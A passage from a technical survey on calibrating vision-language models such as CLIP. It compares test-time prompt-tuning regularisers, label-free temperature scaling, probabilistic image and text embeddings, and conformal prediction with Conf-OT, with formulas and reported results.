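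To find a remedy, Yoon and colleagues ran CLIP with 80 handwritten prompt templates and found that templates with similar accuracy could differ widely in ECE. The image embeddings are the same for every template, so the difference had to come from the text embeddings. Poorly calibrated templates tended to produce text embeddings that were close together.

They measured the spread as the average distance of the class embeddings from their mean. Among templates within three percentage points of the best accuracy on each dataset, the correlation between spread and ECE averaged −0.76 for CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder and −0.70 with a ResNet-50. *A-TPT* (Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Caltech101. The template "a", followed by the class name, had an accuracy of 83.2% and an ECE of 5.66%. "The nearest shape in this image is" had an accuracy of 80.1% and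 an ECE of 10.84%, and its class embeddings were closer together.

### Four regularisers

C-TPT uses the correlation by adding to the entropy loss a term that rewards spread. Later methods use other terms. Below, t_k is the text embedding of class k, scaled to length 1, and K is the number of classes. Each term has its own weight in the full loss.

C-TPT pushes the embeddings away from their centroid μ:

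L_C = −(1/K) Σ_k ‖t_k − μ‖

Sharifdeen, Munir and colleagues (2025), in *O-TPT*, object that embeddings can be far from the centroid and still close to each other. If half the classes sat at one point of the sphere and half at the opposite point, the C-TPT term would be as low as possible, although most classes would have identical neighbours. O-TPT instead pushes every pair towards a right angle:

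L_O = ‖TTᵀ − I‖² = Σ_{j≠k} (t_j · t_k)²

Here T is the matrix with the embeddings as rows and I is the identity matrix. A-TPT increases the angle θ between each class and its nearest neighbour:

L_A = −(1/K) Σ_k min_{j≠k} θ_jk

Its description speaks of maximising the minimum angle, but the formula averages one minimum per class.

The signs matter because training minimises the loss. Suppose two classes have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and tuning lowers it to 0.6. L_C falls from −0.32 to −0.45, L_O from 1.28 to 0.72, and L_A from −0.64 to −0.93 radians, so minimising any of the three terms separates the classes. *D-TPT* (Han and Hwang, 2025) prints the C-TPT term without its minus sign, which would pull the classes together.

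D-TPT works within each embedding instead of between classes. Han and Hwang observed that one coordinate dominates all of CLIP's text embeddings and a different one dominates its image embeddings. They apply a softmax to the D coordinates of each text embedding and penalise the distance from a uniform distribution U:

L_D = (1/K) Σ_k KL(softmax(t_k) ‖ U) = log D − average entropy

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Minimising L_D raises the entropy across coordinates, which reduces the influence of the dominant coordinate. TPT lowers a different entropy, that of the class probabilities.

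### When classes outnumber dimensions

A space with D dimensions can hold at most D vectors at right angles. The ViT-B/16 version of CLIP has 512 dimensions and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so O-TPT cannot reach its target of right angles between all the class vectors. Ahamed and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer A-TPT, whose target is only the largest angles the space allows.

The limit matters little in practice. The sum of squared similarities in L_O cannot fall below K²/D − K, which is 953 for ImageNet. Spread over 999,000 ordered pairs, this gives a typical similarity of only 0.03, or an angle of about 88 degrees. One gradient step leaves the embeddings far from this minimum. On DTD, which has only 47 classes, Choi and colleagues measured an average distance from the centroid of 0.47 after O-TPT, whereas embeddings at right angles would give 0.99. In the A-TPT comparison, O-TPT's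 average ECE was also slightly lower on datasets with more classes than dimensions (4.27%) than on the others (4.44%).

### Accuracy and calibration

The next table gives averages over the 11 datasets with ViT-B/16. The first two columns of figures come from the paper that introduced each method, except for the zero-shot and TPT figures, which are from Yoon and colleagues. The last two columns come from Liang and colleagues, who reran most of the methods under one protocol.

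| Method | Accuracy, original | ECE, original | Accuracy, rerun | ECE, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 63.7% | 4.43% | 63.95% | 4.33% |
| TPT | 65.0% | 11.6% | 65.19% | 11.30% |
| C-TPT | 64.8% | 5.13% | 64.57% | 5.23% |
| O-TPT | 64.41% | 4.23% | 64.05% | 4.77% |
| A-TPT | 64.92% | 2.61% | 64.12% | 4.33% |
| D-TPT | 64.72% | 4.18% | – | – |

All four regularisers remove most of the calibration error that TPT adds. A-TPT's clear lead disappeared in the rerun, where its ECE rose from 3.92% to 7.11% on satellite images and from 4.76% to 8.49% on textures. None of C-TPT, O-TPT and A-TPT had a lower average ECE than zero-shot CLIP in the rerun. TPT improved accuracy by 1.24 points over zero-shot CLIP, but C-TPT kept only half of that gain, A-TPT 0.17 points and O-TPT 0.10 points.

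Han and Hwang also measured how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. With ViT-B/16, D-TPT did better than zero-shot CLIP, while TPT, C-TPT and O-TPT did worse. With ResNet-50, D-TPT lost this advantage, and its ECE was higher than O-TPT's (5.91% against 5.63%).

### Why spread helps here and hurts elsewhere

These results seem to contradict the findings on CoOp. C-TPT, O-TPT and A-TPT improve calibration by increasing the spread of text embeddings, but Wang, Li and Wei found that CoOp spreads the text embeddings of new classes and makes CLIP overconfident on them. Their method, DOR, works by limiting that spread.

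Testing CoOp on new classes does not fully explain the difference. The O-TPT experiments also started from the published CoOp prompt and applied it to ten datasets other than ImageNet. With that prompt, TPT had an ECE of 18.36%, and adding the orthogonality term lowered it to 7.91%.

Geometry accounts for part of the puzzle. For an image embedding v, the gap between the logits of two classes is

z_j − z_k = 100 × v · (t_j − t_k)

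If two text embeddings move apart at right angles to v, this gap stays the same, and so does the model's confidence. CoOp's cross-entropy uses labelled images, so it favours directions that separate images of different classes. The spread terms don't depend on the image, so the same amount of spread can occur with quite different levels of confidence.

Fillioux, Chakraborty and colleagues (*SoC*, 2026) agree with the CoOp account that separation raises confidence. They argue that O-TPT separates similar classes too strongly, because the gradient of a squared similarity is largest for the most similar pairs. For example, annual and permanent crop land, two of the satellite classes, should stay close. Their regulariser, SoC, penalises similarity quadratically up to a threshold and linearly beyond it, so the push between two classes stops growing past that threshold. On the larger ViT-L/14 version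 of CLIP, SoC had an average ECE of 5.4%, against 7.7% for O-TPT. Most of that gain came from satellite images, where SoC had an ECE of 3.2% and O-TPT 17.7%.

The theory behind SoC is weaker than these results. Fillioux and colleagues state that for any image, confidence is at least

1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−α(1 − s)))

where α is CLIP's multiplier and s the highest similarity between two classes. Their proof assumes that the image embedding coincides with the text embedding of the predicted class. Without that assumption the bound fails. An image embedding at right angles to every text has a confidence of 1/K, however far apart the texts are. The theory also leaves the main puzzle open, since TPT without any regulariser had an ECE of 14.9% on ViT-L/14. Even O-TPT's strong separation halved the error.

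Jang, Jeon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Calibration in Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* that the spread term's gradient is the same for every image in a dataset, because the prompt resets after each image and the term depends only on the prompt and the class names. Under plain gradient descent, adding the term therefore amounts to starting from a different, fixed prompt. They also prove that if image embeddings point in random directions, more spread lowers the expected entropy. This is consistent with Wang, Li and Wei's claim that spread raises confidence, though real image embeddings are far from random.

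They attribute the better calibration to flatness instead, meaning that small changes to the prompt have little effect on the loss. Their method, FPP, trains a starting prompt whose text embeddings barely change under small disturbances, while keeping them near the original ones. It uses no images and has no term for spread. On the ten datasets other than ImageNet, TPT with this starting prompt reached 65.37% accuracy and 4.13% ECE, against 64.12% and 4.46% for O-TPT.

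The optimiser may provide a simpler explanation. C-TPT, O-TPT and SoC take their single step with AdamW, whose first step moves each coordinate of the prompt by about the same amount, however large the gradient. A heavily weighted spread term would then determine which way most coordinates move, and entropy minimisation would have little effect on the step. Accuracy and ECE would both return towards their zero-shot values, much as they did in the rerun. This is an inference from the optimiser's formula and would need a direct test.

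Two other results weaken the case for spread as the cause. D-TPT achieves a low ECE with about the same spread as plain TPT, but with a smaller range of logits. Choi and colleagues replaced the entropy loss. They sharpen the confident predictions for the altered copies, soften the rest, and average them all to get p_target. They then minimise KL(p_target ‖ p), where p is the prediction for the original image. Gradients flow through both distributions, so tuning can also reduce the loss by softening an overconfident target. Entropy rose by 0.14 on wrong predictions and fell by 0.25 on right ones. On DTD, ECE dropped from 21.2% to 5.68% while spread increased from 0.32 to 0.50, although the loss contains no spread term.

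Spread is therefore neither necessary (D-TPT) nor sufficient (CoOp) for good calibration. It is not clear from the evidence whether flatness, a smaller logit range or a weaker entropy step explains good calibration, and all three could occur together. Running each regulariser without the entropy loss and recording how confidence changes would help to separate these explanations.

### A temperature without labels

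Ordinary temperature scaling needs labelled images, which TPT does not have. Yoon and colleagues fitted a temperature to TPT's outputs on labelled ImageNet images and applied it to other datasets. This lowered ECE, but by less on average than C-TPT did.

In September 2026, Liang and colleagues proposed using zero-shot CLIP as the reference instead. They first kept TPT's predicted labels but replaced each confidence with the zero-shot confidence for the same image. This alone gave a lower average ECE than C-TPT. But the label and the confidence came from different distributions, so their full method, Confidence-based Temperature Scaling (CoTS), rescales TPT's own probabilities.

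For each test image, CoTS takes the six or so altered copies on which the tuned model has the lowest entropy. It then finds the temperature T that minimises

average over copies of [max p_TPT(copy; T) − max p_zero-shot(copy)]²

and applies T to the logits for the original image. Suppose that on one copy with two possible classes, TPT has a logit gap of 3, or 95% confidence, while zero-shot CLIP has 80%. A confidence of 80% corresponds to a gap of 1.39, so the temperature would be 3/1.39, or about 2.2.

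The table shows the effect of adding CoTS to TPT and to the regularised methods, again with ViT-B/16. The ImageNet variants are the same four as in the DOR experiments. CoTS leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Tuning method | 11 datasets: ECE alone | with CoTS | ImageNet variants: accuracy | ECE alone | with CoTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPT | 11.30% | 4.28% | 60.74% | 11.90% | 5.30% |
| C-TPT | 5.23% | 4.53% | 59.25% | 6.67% | 4.75% |
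| O-TPT | 4.77% | 4.55% | 57.51% | 4.97% | 4.14% |
| A-TPT | 4.33% | 4.38% | 58.20% | 4.34% | 4.43% |
| SoC | 4.31% | 4.44% | 58.12% | 4.87% | 4.37% |

On the 11 datasets, CoTS makes the regularisers largely unnecessary. Plain TPT with CoTS has the lowest ECE in the table and keeps TPT's full accuracy. On the ImageNet variants, the regularised methods remain better calibrated by up to 1.2 points after CoTS, but they are 1.5 to 3.2 points less accurate, so plain TPT is preferable for most uses. A regulariser can still help in E-CoTS, a version in which the final prediction also averages in the altered copies. With E-CoTS, A-TPT reached an ECE of 3.85% on the 11 datasets, against 4.31% for plain TPT, with nearly the same accuracy.

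CoTS also reproduces zero-shot CLIP's miscalibration. Zero-shot CLIP is underconfident on Caltech101, so TPT's extra confidence lowered ECE there from 5.91% to 4.36%. CoTS raised it to 6.13%.

Replacing the entropy loss may work better than correcting its effects. On the ten datasets other than ImageNet, the method of Choi and colleagues averages 65.71% accuracy and 3.65% ECE, compared with 64.82% and 4.37% for CoTS. These figures come from separate papers, and A-TPT's results show how much a rerun can change such a gap.

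## BayesVLM and ProLIP: representing images and texts as distributions

The methods in the previous two sections change where CLIP's text embeddings lie or how sharp its probabilities are, but they still represent every image and text as a single vector. CLIP scales these vectors to length 1, so they don't show how uncertain the model is. The text "a dog" fits thousands of photographs and "a wet spaniel on a red sofa" fits very few, but CLIP represents each text as one point. It also represents a photograph as one point, whether the photograph is familiar or unlike anything in the training data.

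BayesVLM and ProLIP represent each image or text as a probability distribution with a mean and a variance, instead of a single point. BayesVLM calculates the variance from uncertainty about the weights of an already trained model. ProLIP learns the variance during pre-training, the initial training on a very large collection of image-text pairs.

### BayesVLM: uncertainty about the weights

CLIP's image encoder ends by multiplying the image features φ(x) by a matrix P to produce the image embedding, and its text encoder does the same for texts with a matrix Q. Training finds one value for each entry of P and Q, although slightly different matrices would fit the training data almost as well. *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (Baumann, Li and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives each possible matrix a posterior probability, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the matrix's prior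 probability times the likelihood of the training data under it. The prior is a normal distribution centered at zero, which corresponds to the penalty on large weights in CLIP's training.

The exact posterior is too expensive to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights θ*. Near its peak, the logarithm of the posterior falls away roughly like a parabola:

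log p(θ | data) ≈ constant − ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

This is the logarithm of a normal distribution with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at θ*. For a single weight, the standard deviation is 0.5 when H = 4 and 0.1 when H = 100. When the curvature H is large, even a small change in the weight would make the model fit the data much worse, so the data determine the weight precisely.

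This is harder to apply to CLIP because the usual formulas assume that training examples are independent given the weights, whereas CLIP's loss compares each image with every text in its batch. BayesVLM splits the loss into two classification problems. One picks the right text for each image while the text embeddings stay fixed, and the other picks the right image for each text. BayesVLM therefore treats the uncertainty in P as independent of the uncertainty in Q, which can't be strictly true because CLIP learned the two matrices together. Baumann and colleagues defend this simplification by noting that the approximation is centred on the jointly trained weights and that they measured only moderate curvature linking the two matrices.

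BayesVLM leaves the rest of each encoder fixed and approximates the Hessian by a product of two smaller matrices. The embedding of image x then has

mean P φ(x) and covariance [φ(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ φ(x)] B⁻¹

where A summarises the image features in the training data and B the curvature of the loss with respect to the embedding, each with a term for the prior. Only the number in square brackets depends on the image. It is large when the features point in directions that are rare in the training data, so the variance is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The pattern of variance across dimensions, B⁻¹, is the same for every image.

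### From variance to confidence

If both embeddings are random, so is their cosine similarity. Let coordinate i of the image embedding have mean μ_i and variance σ_i², and let the same coordinate of the text embedding have mean ν_i and variance τ_i². Because the two are independent, their product has mean μ_i ν_i and variance

(μ_i² + σ_i²)(ν_i² + τ_i²) − μ_i² ν_i² = σ_i²(ν_i² + τ_i²) + μ_i² τ_i²

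BayesVLM adds these up over the coordinates, which it treats as independent, and divides by the typical lengths of the two vectors:

mean similarity ≈ Σ μ_i ν_i / (L_image L_text)

variance ≈ Σ [σ_i²(ν_i² + τ_i²) + μ_i² τ_i²] / (L_image² L_text²)

with L_image² = Σ(μ_i² + σ_i²) and L_text² = Σ(ν_i² + τ_i²). Variance makes the typical lengths larger, so it already lowers the mean similarity a little.

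Most of the effect on confidence comes from the next step, the probit approximation. For two classes whose logit gap has mean m and variance v,

confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

With no variance, a gap of 3 gives 95% confidence. A variance of 4 divides the gap by 1.60 and lowers confidence to about 87%, the same effect as applying a temperature of 1.6 to this image only. Since CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, a variance of 4 corresponds to a standard deviation of just 0.02 in the difference between two similarities.

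With more classes, BayesVLM divides each logit by a factor that depends on that logit's own variance. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change the predicted label. For example, logits of 30 and 27 with variances of 4 and 2.5 become 18.7 and 19.2, so the second class becomes the predicted label. Accuracy hardly changed in the experiments, so such changes must be rare or roughly cancel out.

The table shows Baumann and colleagues' results for OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, averaged over seven datasets. Test-time augmentation combines predictions for many altered copies of an image.

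| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 74.0% | 1.09 | 6.24% |
| Temperature scaling | 74.0% | 1.02 | 3.75% |
| Test-time augmentation | 73.5% | 1.10 | 6.52% |
| BayesVLM | 74.2% | 1.02 | 2.28% |

BayesVLM had the lowest ECE on all seven datasets. The largest gain was on UCF101, a dataset of human actions, where ECE fell from 11.52% to 3.57%. The comparison with temperature scaling is fair because both methods used labelled ImageNet images. BayesVLM used them to set the weight of the estimated curvature, so it requires some labels even though it involves no training.

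The two methods have the same negative log-likelihood, however, so BayesVLM may mainly be setting a better overall level of confidence for each dataset. If its variance identified individual errors, it should achieve a better likelihood than a single temperature for all images.

BayesVLM adds less than 5% to the running time of a base-size CLIP model, while test-time augmentation multiplied the computation by about 80. BayesVLM also works when a model's training data are secret. Baumann and colleagues estimated the curvature on a different public collection of image-text pairs, and average ECE stayed at 2.3%, although it rose from 2.06% to 3.89% on the scene photographs of SUN397.

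The variance can also guide active learning, in which a program chooses images for people to label next. One selection rule, EPIG, picks the images whose labels should most reduce uncertainty about predictions on the target data. In tests on household objects and ImageNet variants, EPIG with BayesVLM's variances led to higher accuracy than choosing images at random or by entropy. A stronger baseline, which used entropy but chose only among images close to the target data, matched EPIG's accuracy on product photographs and sketches, though EPIG had a better likelihood. Some of EPIG's gain therefore comes from choosing images close to the target data.

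### ProLIP: learning the variance during pre-training

Chun, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training*, trained a dual-encoder model, ProLIP, that outputs a mean and a variance in each dimension for every image and text. Earlier models of this kind used a separate module to predict the variance. ProLIP instead adds one "uncertainty token" to the input, and the encoder's output at that position gives the logarithm of the variances. This requires almost no additional parameters. The variances start very small, at about 0.00005 per dimension, which keeps early training stable.

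The main loss scores each pair of image v and text t by

s = a [μ_v · μ_t − ½ Σ_i (σ²_v,i + σ²_t,i)] + b

L = log(1 + exp(−y s))

where y is 1 for a matching pair and −1 for any other, and a and b are learned numbers. The loss is SigLIP's, with a deduction for variance. For a matching pair, variance lowers the score and raises the loss, so training reduces it. For a non-matching pair, variance lowers the loss, most of all when the two means are similar. A caption such as "a dog" often shares a batch with dog photographs that belong to other captions. These count as non-matching, so the caption's variance grows. "A wet spaniel on a red sofa" rarely meets such near-matches and keeps a small variance.

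This loss alone did not always give sensible variances. A caption as general as "photo", for example, did not always get a large one. Chun and colleagues therefore added an inclusion loss, which is meant to make the distribution of a specific input lie inside that of a more general one. For distributions with densities p₁ and p₂, they define

H(1 inside 2) = log ∫ p₁² p₂ − log ∫ p₁ p₂²

and minimise log(1 + exp(−1000 H)). For two bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 2, H is 0.49 when the narrow curve comes first and −0.49 when the wide one does. The loss applies to two relationships. Each image should lie inside its caption, and each input should lie inside a copy of itself with 75% of its tokens masked.

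H is a weaker test than its name suggests, because in one dimension its sign depends only on which variance is larger. A narrow curve therefore counts as "inside" a wide one even if their centres are far apart. The inclusion loss mostly orders the variances, and the main loss has to bring the means together.

The trained variances largely follow the intended order. Texts have higher variances than images, which Chun and colleagues attribute to the inclusion loss. In a web collection of roughly three million captions, shorter captions tended to have higher variances, and "film series" had the highest. In HierarCaps, a dataset that describes each image at four levels of detail, variance likewise falls from general captions such as "bird" to full descriptions. Images with high variances often show a single object on a white background, which many different captions could fit. Some of this pattern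 results from training on masked inputs, which explicitly rewards higher variance for inputs with less information.

ProLIP's variances are thus mainly aleatoric, because more training would not make "a dog" specific. BayesVLM's variances are epistemic. Since "a dog" is vague but very common in the training data, it should have a high variance in ProLIP and a low one in BayesVLM. The reverse could be true of a sharp photograph of a rare machine.

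Learning variances did not reduce accuracy. After training on 1.28 billion image-text pairs, ProLIP classified 67.8% of ImageNet correctly, against 67.2% for CLIP and 67.4% for SigLIP. Its average over 38 tasks was 57.9%, against 57.1% for CLIP and 56.7% for SigLIP. Its average on retrieval (finding the text for an image or the reverse) was slightly lower, at 53.0% against 53.4% for both. These differences are small and do not show that the variances themselves are useful. When Chun and colleagues used the variances to discard uncertain prompt templates, ImageNet accuracy rose by less than 0.1 points. A method that reweighted the templates raised accuracy from 74.6% to 75.8%, but needed nine labelled images per class.

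ProLIP's score subtracts the variances, which limits their effect in classification. An image's variance lowers its score for every class by the same amount, so it changes neither the predicted label nor the softmax probabilities. The text variances differ between classes but are the same for every image. BayesVLM's formulas avoid this limit by dividing the logits by a factor. Baumann and colleagues applied them to PCME++, a forerunner of ProLIP with learned variances, and average ECE over the seven datasets fell from 12.5% to 6.7%.

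### Adding distributions to a frozen model

Pre-training on a billion pairs takes a lot of compute, and it replaces the models that people already use. *ProbVLM* (Upadhyay, Karthik and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first method that turns the embeddings of a frozen VLM into distributions. It trains two small networks, one for images and one for texts, that take an embedding and predict a centre, a width and a shape for every coordinate. One part of the loss keeps the centre close to the original embedding. The other trains an image's distribution to give high probability to its caption's embedding, and a caption's distribution to give high probability to its image's embedding, so an image with many different captions needs a wide distribution. The predicted width gives the aleatoric variance. For the epistemic variance, ProbVLM runs each network several times with random units switched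 off and measures how much the predicted centres vary.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested the variances on retrieval. They sorted queries by level of uncertainty and measured Recall@1, the share of queries whose top result is a correct match, at each level. Their combined score is −S × R², which is at best 1. S is the rank correlation between uncertainty and recall, and R² measures how closely the decline in recall follows a straight line. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, ProbVLM scored 0.93 with images as queries, and the best of three baselines scored 0.68. With captions as queries, ProbVLM scored only 0.10.

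This score ignores how steep the decline is. If recall at five equally large levels is 52%, 51%, 50%, 49% and 48%, the score is a perfect 1, but the AUROC is about 52%, barely better than guessing. A high score therefore shows that average recall falls as variance rises, but variance may still be a poor predictor of recall for any single query.

Ju, Andersson and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the Asymmetric Uncertainty Structure of Pre-trained VLMs on the Unit Hypersphere*, argue that only texts need a distribution. A word like "dog" covers countless animals, whereas a photograph usually shows one particular dog. Their method, AsymVLM, also respects the fact that CLIP's embeddings lie on a sphere. It gives each text a mean direction μ and a concentration κ, and scores an image embedding z by its log-likelihood:

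score = κ μ · z + log C(κ)

where C(κ) makes the total probability equal to one. A specific text has a large κ, so it gives a high score to images near μ and a very low score to others. A vague text has a small κ and gives moderate scores over a wide area.

Ju and colleagues examined these concentrations on the same four-level captions that Chun and colleagues used. Uncertainty was highest for the most general captions and fell with each level of detail and with the number of tokens. The likelihood of the matching image rose with detail. AsymVLM also improved retrieval. On COCO, Recall@1 rose from 50.0% to 56.1% in one direction and from 30.4% to 39.2% in the other, while ProbVLM slightly lowered both. (The paper labels the higher figures as text-to-image, but the CLIP results of Upadhyay and colleagues suggest that the labels are switched.)

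The distributions let AsymVLM reject images that fit none of the labels. Ju and colleagues added "a photo" as an extra class, so that an image unlike every named class could match this vague text best. They tested it on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the named classes. AsymVLM rejected 58.7% of the CIFAR-100 images and classified 85.7% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. CLIP rejected 0.9% and classified 88.8% correctly. Rejecting images below a confidence threshold caught 56.0% of the CIFAR-100 images, but only 64.6% of the CIFAR-10 images were classified correctly. However, AsymVLM's training on COCO reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 itself to 47.7%, from 64.2% for the original CLIP. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO reduced it to 30.0%.

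GroVE, introduced in *Probabilistic Embeddings for Frozen Vision-Language Models* (Venkataramanan, Bodesheim and Denzler, 2025), uses Gaussian processes, which fit smooth functions and give less certain predictions far from the training data. It represents each image-text pair as one point in a space of five or ten dimensions. One Gaussian process maps the point to the image embedding and another maps it to the text embedding. For a new input, GroVE searches for the point that best explains the input's embedding and uses the variance of the process there as its uncertainty estimate.

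GroVE's comparison includes a simple baseline, the cosine distance between the query and its match. On photographs of birds and flowers, where this distance was nearly useless, GroVE had the higher −S × R² in all eight tests. On the everyday photographs of COCO and Flickr30k, the cosine distance scored higher in three of eight tests. In one of these, which used BLIP with COCO captions as queries, it scored 0.80 and GroVE scored 0.22. For familiar subjects, a distribution may therefore add nothing to the cosine distance that CLIP-type models already provide.

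GroVE's lead over ProbVLM is less certain. Venkataramanan and colleagues measured a score of 0.14 for ProbVLM on COCO with images as queries, but the original ProbVLM paper reported 0.93. The rerun by Ju and colleagues implies scores of about 0.93 and 0.98 in the two directions, so the 0.14 probably comes from a poor reimplementation. GroVE also reduced ECE on visual question answering from 0.56 to 0.24, but Venkataramanan and colleagues do not specify whether these are fractions or percentages. GroVE's confidence in an answer is one minus that answer's share of a softmax over all candidates' uncertainties. With ten candidates these confidences add up to nine, so they are not probabilities in the usual sense.

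*BayesAdapter* (Morales-Álvarez, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2024) puts a distribution on a classifier's weights, as BayesVLM does, but learns it from labelled images of the task. It builds on CLAP, which learns one weight vector w_c per class and penalises its squared distance from the class's text embedding t_c. The paper shows that CLAP finds the single most probable weights under a normal prior centred on t_c. BayesAdapter instead learns a normal distribution over the weights, with one variance per class, and averages the predictions of several sampled sets of weights.

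| Method (ViT-B/16) | Accuracy | ECE | Share answered at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLAP | 76.98% | 5.35% | 12.5% |
| CrossModal | 75.88% | 3.89% | 17.3% |
| BayesAdapter | 76.42% | 3.84% | 21.9% |

These figures are averages over 11 datasets and over settings with one to 32 labelled images per class. CrossModal is the best calibrated of the seven earlier adapters in the comparison. All three methods were right on at least 99% of the images they answered, so BayesAdapter answered more images at the same standard of accuracy. With only one labelled image per class, none of the methods met that standard.

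The distribution itself may not be responsible. CLAP is underconfident, and averaging over uncertain weights normally lowers confidence, yet BayesAdapter is more confident than CLAP. The more likely cause is a weaker pull towards the original text embeddings. In a separate experiment with a different image encoder, loosening BayesAdapter's prior from a standard deviation of 0.0001 to 1 raised the share answered from 3.1% to 12.0%. A version of CLAP with a weaker penalty, or with a temperature below 1, would be a useful comparison.

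The next table compares what each method treats as random. Among other methods, *FUSE* adds the diversity of a model's answers to embedding variance, and Dirichlet training makes a classifier predict a distribution over class probabilities.

| Method | What has a distribution | What it trains | Main kind of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| BayesVLM | Final projection matrices | Nothing | Epistemic |
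| ProLIP | Image and text embeddings | The whole model | Aleatoric |
| ProbVLM | Image and text embeddings | Two small networks | Both, separately |
| AsymVLM | Text embeddings | One small network | Aleatoric |
| GroVE | Image and text embeddings | Two Gaussian processes | Both, combined |
| BayesAdapter | Classifier weights | A distribution over the weights | Epistemic |

### Vague captions and wrong answers

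In text-to-image retrieval, the effects of a vague query are hard to distinguish from model error. A search for "a dog" among thousands of photographs will often miss the one labelled correct, because many others fit equally well. Chun and colleagues note that more than 80% of valid image-caption matches in COCO are counted as wrong. A variance that predicts low recall may therefore partly predict missing annotations rather than retrieval errors.

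The experiments do not rule out caption length as a simpler explanation. In both ProLIP and AsymVLM, shorter texts have higher variances, and short captions make worse queries. The retrieval comparisons do not include word count as a baseline, so it is unclear how much a trained distribution adds beyond it.

Text uncertainty is little help in classification, because the class names are the same for every photograph. Predicting which photographs a model will get wrong requires a useful variance for images, and the evidence on whether these methods provide one conflicts. With both ProbVLM and GroVE, recall was lower for image queries with high variance. But when Ju and colleagues changed AsymVLM to represent images instead of texts as distributions, recall did not fall as uncertainty rose. ProbVLM's image variances were more successful at comparing whole models. Among three fine-tuned versions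 of CLIP, the one with the lowest average variance on a set of unlabelled images was the best on three of four datasets and second best on the other.

In masking experiments, image variance in BayesVLM, ProbVLM and GroVE rises as more of the image is hidden, which shows that it responds to missing information. But a model can also be wrong about a complete photograph. A more direct test of whether variance predicts errors would compare its AUROC with that of ordinary softmax confidence on unaltered photographs, and check whether combining the two beats softmax confidence alone.

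## Conf-OT: label sets with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction guarantees how often its label sets contain the true label, whereas none of the methods so far guarantees how often a model will be right. If the user chooses 90% coverage, the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on average. Images that are hard to classify usually get larger sets, so set size serves as the uncertainty estimate.

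### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a classifier and a calibration set of n labelled images that played no part in training it. It has three steps:

1. Give each calibration image a score that is high when the model finds the true label implausible. The simplest score is 1 − p(true label).
2. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the allowed error rate.
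3. For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and keep all labels that score no higher than the threshold.

With 99 calibration images and an allowed error of 10%, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives the four possible labels of a new image probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

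The guarantee holds if the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. The true label's score for the new image is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores (ignoring ties), and 90 of those ranks fall within the threshold. The model's probabilities don't need to be accurate. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are large. If the calibration photographs come from one hospital and the new ones from another, the images may not be exchangeable, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

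The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over images, so 100% coverage on easy images and 80% on an equal number of hard ones would satisfy it. It is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration images, the actual coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

The guarantee holds for any score, but the choice of score affects the size of the sets and which images they cover. The simple score above is called LAC (least ambiguous classifier) and tends to give the smallest sets. Under APS (adaptive prediction sets), a label's score is the total probability of all more likely labels, plus a random fraction of its own probability. In the example, the label with a probability of 0.30 would score between 0.55 and 0.85. RAPS, a regularised version of APS, adds a small penalty for each step down the ranking, which discourages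 very large sets.

In *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models*, Fuchs, Bary and Macq (2026) give an example of uneven coverage. They aimed for 90% coverage on Oxford Pets, a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, using CLIP with the ViT-B/16 image encoder. With LAC, the sets for the worst-covered breed contained the right answer only 11% of the time. With APS, the worst-covered breed had 90% coverage, but the average set grew from 1.06 labels to 1.63.

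### Conf-OT

Most earlier work on conformal image classification used models trained on the same kind of images as the calibration set. CLIP learned from a general collection of internet images, which may contain few examples of a particular task. Silva-Rodríguez, Ben Ayed and Dolz (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction for Zero-Shot Models* that this mismatch makes the label sets larger but leaves the coverage guarantee intact.

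Tuning CLIP on the calibration labels breaks exchangeability. The tuned model was trained on the right answers for the calibration images, so it gives those answers unusually high probabilities. The threshold then becomes too strict for new images, and coverage falls below the target.

Conf-OT, which Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, adjusts CLIP's predictions for the calibration images and the new images together. It treats classification as an optimal transport problem, which here means sharing out images among classes so that total similarity is as high as possible while each class receives a fixed share. With n calibration images and r new ones, it chooses the amounts q_ki to maximise

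Σ_k Σ_i q_ki z_ki + entropy of q

subject to Σ_i q_ki = f_k and Σ_k q_ki = 1/(n + r)

where z_ki is CLIP's logit for class k and image i, and f_k is the share of calibration images with label k. The entropy term keeps the assignments soft.

The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this by repeated rescaling. It starts from a table of exp(z_ki), with a row for each class and a column for each image. It rescales every row to add up to f_k, then every column to add up to 1/(n + r), and repeats this three times. Suppose the "river" row holds 25% of the total in a set of satellite photographs, but only 10% of the calibration images show rivers. The first rescaling multiplies that row by 0.4, which lowers "river" for every image, so other classes can rank higher. Finally, rescaling each column to add up to 1 gives the class probabilities for that image, which are used in ordinary split conformal prediction.

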